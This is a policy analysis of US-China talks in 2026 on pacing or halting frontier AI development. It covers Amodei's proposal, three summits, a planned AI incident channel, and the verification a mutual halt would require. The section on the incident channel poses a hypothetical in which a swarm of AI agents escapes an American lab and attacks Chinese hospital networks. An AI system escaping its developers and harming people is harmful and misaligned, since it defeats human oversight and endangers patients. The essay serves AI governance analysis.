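In November, Amodei (2026), the most prominent advocate of pacing, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons, only the first of which is about China: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

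He instead proposed a law that combined mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. He still wanted export controls and talks with China.

A security official may find this package reassuring because it comes from a company that wants America to stay ahead. But the official could ask why the government should prepare for a halt that even Amodei considers undesirable. He partly answered this in a parenthesis, where he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His support for continuing therefore depends on a judgement that could change, and a government might want to be prepared for that. But his promise does not cover Anthropic's American or Chinese competitors. A mutual halt would let Anthropic stop without losing the market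 to them.

### Which refusals were about China

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Open" means that none of the decisions or statements described above settles the question.

| Measure | Washington's response | Ground for any refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Accepted, if companies volunteer | None |
| Internal safety teams, outside evaluators and auditors | Accepted, if companies volunteer | None |
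| A hotline with China for reporting AI incidents | Accepted | None |
| New binding rules on AI companies | Refused for now, though the Accord leaves room for later laws | Any limit: Trump says his existing powers are enough, and Vance prefers cooperation |
| A slowdown by American companies | Refused | Both: Trump says it would please China, and that AI needs no further guardrails |
| Public support for tools to verify pacing | Open | – |
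| A speed limit on self-improving AI that binds China too | Open, but unlikely while Trump rejects a slowdown | His China objection would mostly fall away; his objection to guardrails would remain |
| A verified mutual halt | Open | The same |

Advocates of halt readiness can take some encouragement from the first three rows. While the president was mocking the idea of slowing down, officials accepted testing, auditing and a channel to Beijing, all of which would be useful in a halt. But they accepted these measures for other reasons, and none of them commits Washington to stopping anything.

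The refusals are less encouraging because a plan to bind China would address only one of Trump's objections, that a slowdown would help China. It wouldn't address his other objection, that he already has all the control he needs. A serious incident that his existing powers failed to contain might change his mind about that, but better inspections in China probably wouldn't.

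## How Beijing reads the proposals, and what the two governments have agreed

A mutual halt would need Beijing's agreement, but neither government has publicly proposed one to the other, so nobody knows how China would answer. The best evidence is how Chinese officials reacted when American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026 and what the two governments agreed to at three summits that year.

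### The "fear-mongering" remark

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

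Guo's remark is more ambiguous in Chinese than in English, where it sounds like a refusal to believe that AI is dangerous. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese report of the same briefing, quotes him as criticising people who spread "all kinds of threat narratives". The threat could be AI, as Xinhua's headline writer took it, or China. The reporter who questioned Guo had mentioned both the executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo's complaint about confrontation fits Amodei's view of China better than it fits the call for a slowdown, which Guo neither accepted nor rejected in that answer.

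Amodei made it easy for Beijing to reply this way by calling for a slowdown and continued chip controls in the same essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) presents the ministry's reply mainly as a response to the controls. It also reports that the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay in an editorial, as part of a wider Chinese complaint that America is trying to hold China back.

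### Whether a halt would protect America's lead

A Chinese official has good reason to be suspicious of a halt if American companies are ahead but losing their lead. Whether a halt would hurt China depends on what would have happened without one. Suppose America is six months ahead and both countries stop for six months. The rates of progress below are illustrative, and the last row uses the earlier example of automated research.

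| What would happen without a halt | US lead after six months without a halt | US lead after a halt | Effect of the halt on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains two months on America | 4 months | 6 months | Two months worse off |
| Both advance at the same pace | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Only America automates its AI research | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months better off |

When Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, the first row probably looked realistic in Beijing. By late November, progress in Chinese models seemed to be slowing, so the objection that a slowdown would preserve a shrinking American lead was stronger in September than in December. If American labs are close to automating their research, Beijing may have more to gain from a halt than Washington.

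Chip controls make the bargain worse for China in every row. If America kept building data centres during the halt while China struggled to get chips, America would restart the race with a larger advantage in compute, even though the gap between their models had not grown. To prevent that, Chinese negotiators might ask for a limit on new AI data centres in both countries. A joint stop on making AI chips would also preserve the balance of compute, but Beijing would be reluctant to interrupt its effort to build a domestic chip industry.

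### What Chinese officials and experts support

Xi Jinping has spoken more warmly about coordination than Trump has. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), he told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that they should use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to continue their AI dialogue and prevent misuse together. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him saying that AI development should be "always under human control".

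This commits China to very little. A government can promise human control and still build more powerful systems as fast as it can, and American labs would say that they intend to control theirs too. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. When Xi warns of AI *anquan* risks, he could be thinking of foreign hackers, content that threatens the Communist Party, or systems that escape their developers. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for a system to prevent and manage such risks, and his ministry works mainly on counter-espionage and political security. Two governments could sign a statement about AI *anquan* while fearing different things, which would make it hard for them to agree on what should trigger a halt.

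China also prefers broader institutions to a two-country deal. In July 2026 Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the World AI Conference there that month, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An organisation with many members could support a halt by bringing in countries outside the US–China agreement. But Michael Kratsios and others who object to international control of AI are unlikely to find it more acceptable if China leads the organisation.

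China's support for open-source AI is a further difficulty. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train the model further, and no government can recall the copies. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large amounts of further training, so China would have to restrict something it now promotes abroad as a benefit to poorer countries.

Some Chinese commentators go further than Xi on practical cooperation. After the September summit, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a state-run news site, proposed that the two countries use their dialogue to assess risks together. Its suggested topics include limits on how people use AI, keeping systems controllable and dealing with sudden incidents. It also criticised technology barriers, another apparent reference to American controls. Fudan University's centre for AI governance thought the May summit had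 helped to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing (*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026).

Joint risk assessment could help the two governments agree on a trigger, but the commentary doesn't suggest slowing development. Because the state controls the site, the commentary is better evidence of what Beijing is willing to let people discuss than of independent expert opinion.

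### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media had reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this agenda. Unexpected behaviour is the closest of the three to the dangers a halt would address.

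The next talks took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations. Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

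Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of the agreements. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the AI passages from both side by side in English.

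| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two countries agreed to establish them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
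| Terminology | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |

The two texts agree on almost everything practical, so an American official doesn't have to take Washington's word that China accepted the dialogue and the channel. The disagreement over terminology could cause trouble later. In most writing about AI risk, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, which MIRI's treaty is meant to stop anyone from building. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI. If the two governments ever negotiated a limit on "super intelligence", they would first have to settle whether the term included chatbots or only systems that nobody could control.

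They also agreed to soon sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts cited in the article thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

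### Bessent's aims and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before he left for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue at a dinner in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also said he wanted the incident channel for prompt warnings. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences properly, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

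The exchange on testing would be the most useful of these for halt readiness, because a trigger for a halt would need tests that both countries trusted. The two countries could also compare testing methods without revealing their best models.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In September the two governments had published nearly identical terms, but this time their accounts had much less in common:

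- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).
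- Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- Xinhua's readout, by Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, has Xi calling for coordination against AI risks and for human control, and Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence". It includes nothing about guardrails, joint rules, military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

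Governments leave things out of their readouts, so the omission from Xinhua's doesn't prove that Trump and Bessent were wrong. Xi may well have said something about human control that Bessent understood as a promise about the military. But America would find it hard to hold China to a promise China has not published, so a halt would require both governments to sign the same text.

Even Bessent's version is vague. He referred first to "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, and then to "major" military actions, which might not. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is also only partly new, since President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It concerns how armed forces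 use AI, so both countries could honour it fully while training models as fast as they liked.

EconoTimes reports that, at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His "minimum guardrails" are therefore unlikely to include a limit on development.

Yang and Wang report that the two presidents agreed at the meeting to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the phrase both governments now use for the relationship. The plan could cover AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chips,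 and that starting there could build trust.

### What an incident channel can do

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three summits. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American lab and starts attacking hospital networks in China. Without a warning, Chinese officials might conclude the American government was behind the attack and retaliate. American officials could use the channel to tell them within minutes what the agents were, which weaknesses they were exploiting and that nobody had ordered the attack. Security officials in both countries should want this whether or not they support a halt.

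The two governments have agreed to create the channel, but it provides only a warning. Neither has promised to respond to one by halting the training of similar systems, letting the other check the lab, or even investigating. According to Berkowitz, it is still unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what kind of notice each country would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments can tell yet whether the channel is working.

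Each country also has reasons to keep quiet. Reporting an escaped system would reveal something about how capable the lab's best model was and how poorly the lab had secured it. If the incident happened at a private company, the government might not know about it in time. The channel will probably work best for incidents the other country would notice anyway, such as an attack on its networks, and worst for a near miss inside a lab. A near miss could be the better reason to halt, because it would leave time to act.

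Some people have compared the channel with the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and concluded the test ban weeks later, but the test ban came from separate diplomatic negotiations, not from the hotline.

The channel could still become part of a halt if the governments added to it. They would first need a common list of incidents, ranked by severity, and a deadline for reporting each kind. They could then agree that the most serious incidents would trigger an urgent meeting of technical experts, and later that certain findings by those experts would trigger a halt. American agencies haven't yet agreed on a definition of an AI incident, so the first step would also take some domestic work.

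### Which parts of halt readiness exist

The table sets the public record in early December 2026 against what a mutual halt would need.

| Component | Position between the two governments |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI risks | Agreed, in both official texts |
| Channel for warning of incidents | Agreed, in both official texts, with no public rules for using it |
| Shared methods for testing models | Under discussion, as one of Bessent's aims |
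| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed according to Bessent, but missing from Xinhua's readout |
| "Minimum guardrails" or joint safety rules | Agreed in principle according to Trump, but undefined |
| A list of incidents or capabilities that would trigger a halt | No public proposal from either government |
| A shared register of chips and data centres | No public proposal |
| Inspections or other verification | No public proposal |
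| A limit on training or on automated AI research | No public proposal, and Trump opposes slowing down |
| Penalties for a breach, and terms for resuming work | No public proposal |

The first two components help the governments talk, and the testing exchange could help them measure AI systems. Nothing yet would let either government stop AI development or check that the other had stopped. The summits have done little to raise the chance, in the earlier model, that a halt would bind China, because China has not agreed to anything it could break by training an AI system.

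Arms control also began with talks, as a supporter of readiness might point out, and the two governments moved fairly quickly from a general promise in May to a named channel in September. But they can talk about risks without revealing secrets or slowing down, while a chip register or an inspection would require them to do both. Their quick progress so far is therefore weak evidence that they will agree to those harder steps.

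### How American officials interpret China's participation

In May, Bessent said he doubted that there would be any talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to put American practices and values into the guardrails and "then roll those out to the world". On this view, China is negotiating because America is ahead, so the talks are a reason for America to stay ahead. In the public statements from the summits, no serving American official described China's participation as proof that it would accept a mutual halt, or as a trick to gain time.

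Bessent was still saying much the same in November. In New York he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. After Shenzhen he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent supports cooperation that does not affect the race. A mutual halt would stop it, so his support for the dialogue is weak evidence that he would support a halt.

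Trump relies more on his relationship with Xi. Ng reports that in Shenzhen he assured Xi their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power. An agreement that depended on that relationship would do little to help an intelligence agency find a hidden data centre, and it might not survive either man's departure.

The clearest case for suspicion comes from outside the government, in McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he thinks is the only way to change Beijing's calculations. American policy in November came fairly close to this. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi, and the talks went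 ahead anyway. If China hoped that talking would win it easier access to chips, it had gained little by then.

Officials have a real difficulty in interpreting Chinese behaviour, because a government that wanted a halt and a government that wanted to stall would both agree to talk. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40% chance that China would honour a halt. The other figures here are also illustrative:

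| What China does | Chance of this if it would honour a halt | Chance of this if it is stalling | Official's new estimate that it would honour a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a dialogue | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Accepts a trial inspection of a large working data centre | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Refuses the trial inspection | 40% | 90% | 23% |

Joining the dialogue hardly changes the estimate, but the trial inspection changes it a great deal in either direction, because a country planning to cheat would have more to lose from showing inspectors how its data centres work. The inspected site would have to be a working one, since even a stalling government could safely open a site built for show. America would need to offer the same access in return, and some officials would refuse for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman describe.

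Timing adds to the suspicion. China has most to gain from a halt when it is falling behind, which is also when American officials are most likely to see a Chinese offer as an attempt to buy time. Chinese officials had the same reason to distrust the American executives who asked for a slowdown in September, when China seemed to be catching up. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the competitive value they place on AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

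An American official therefore can't yet cite a Chinese refusal as a reason to reject readiness. Xi has repeatedly asked for more coordination, and Washington has not tested how much he would accept. American officials could easily test this in the next round of the dialogue by proposing a short list of incidents that each country must report and asking for a trial inspection on equal terms. But Trump would have to want to know the answer, and his remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would be unhappy if Xi accepted a limit on development.
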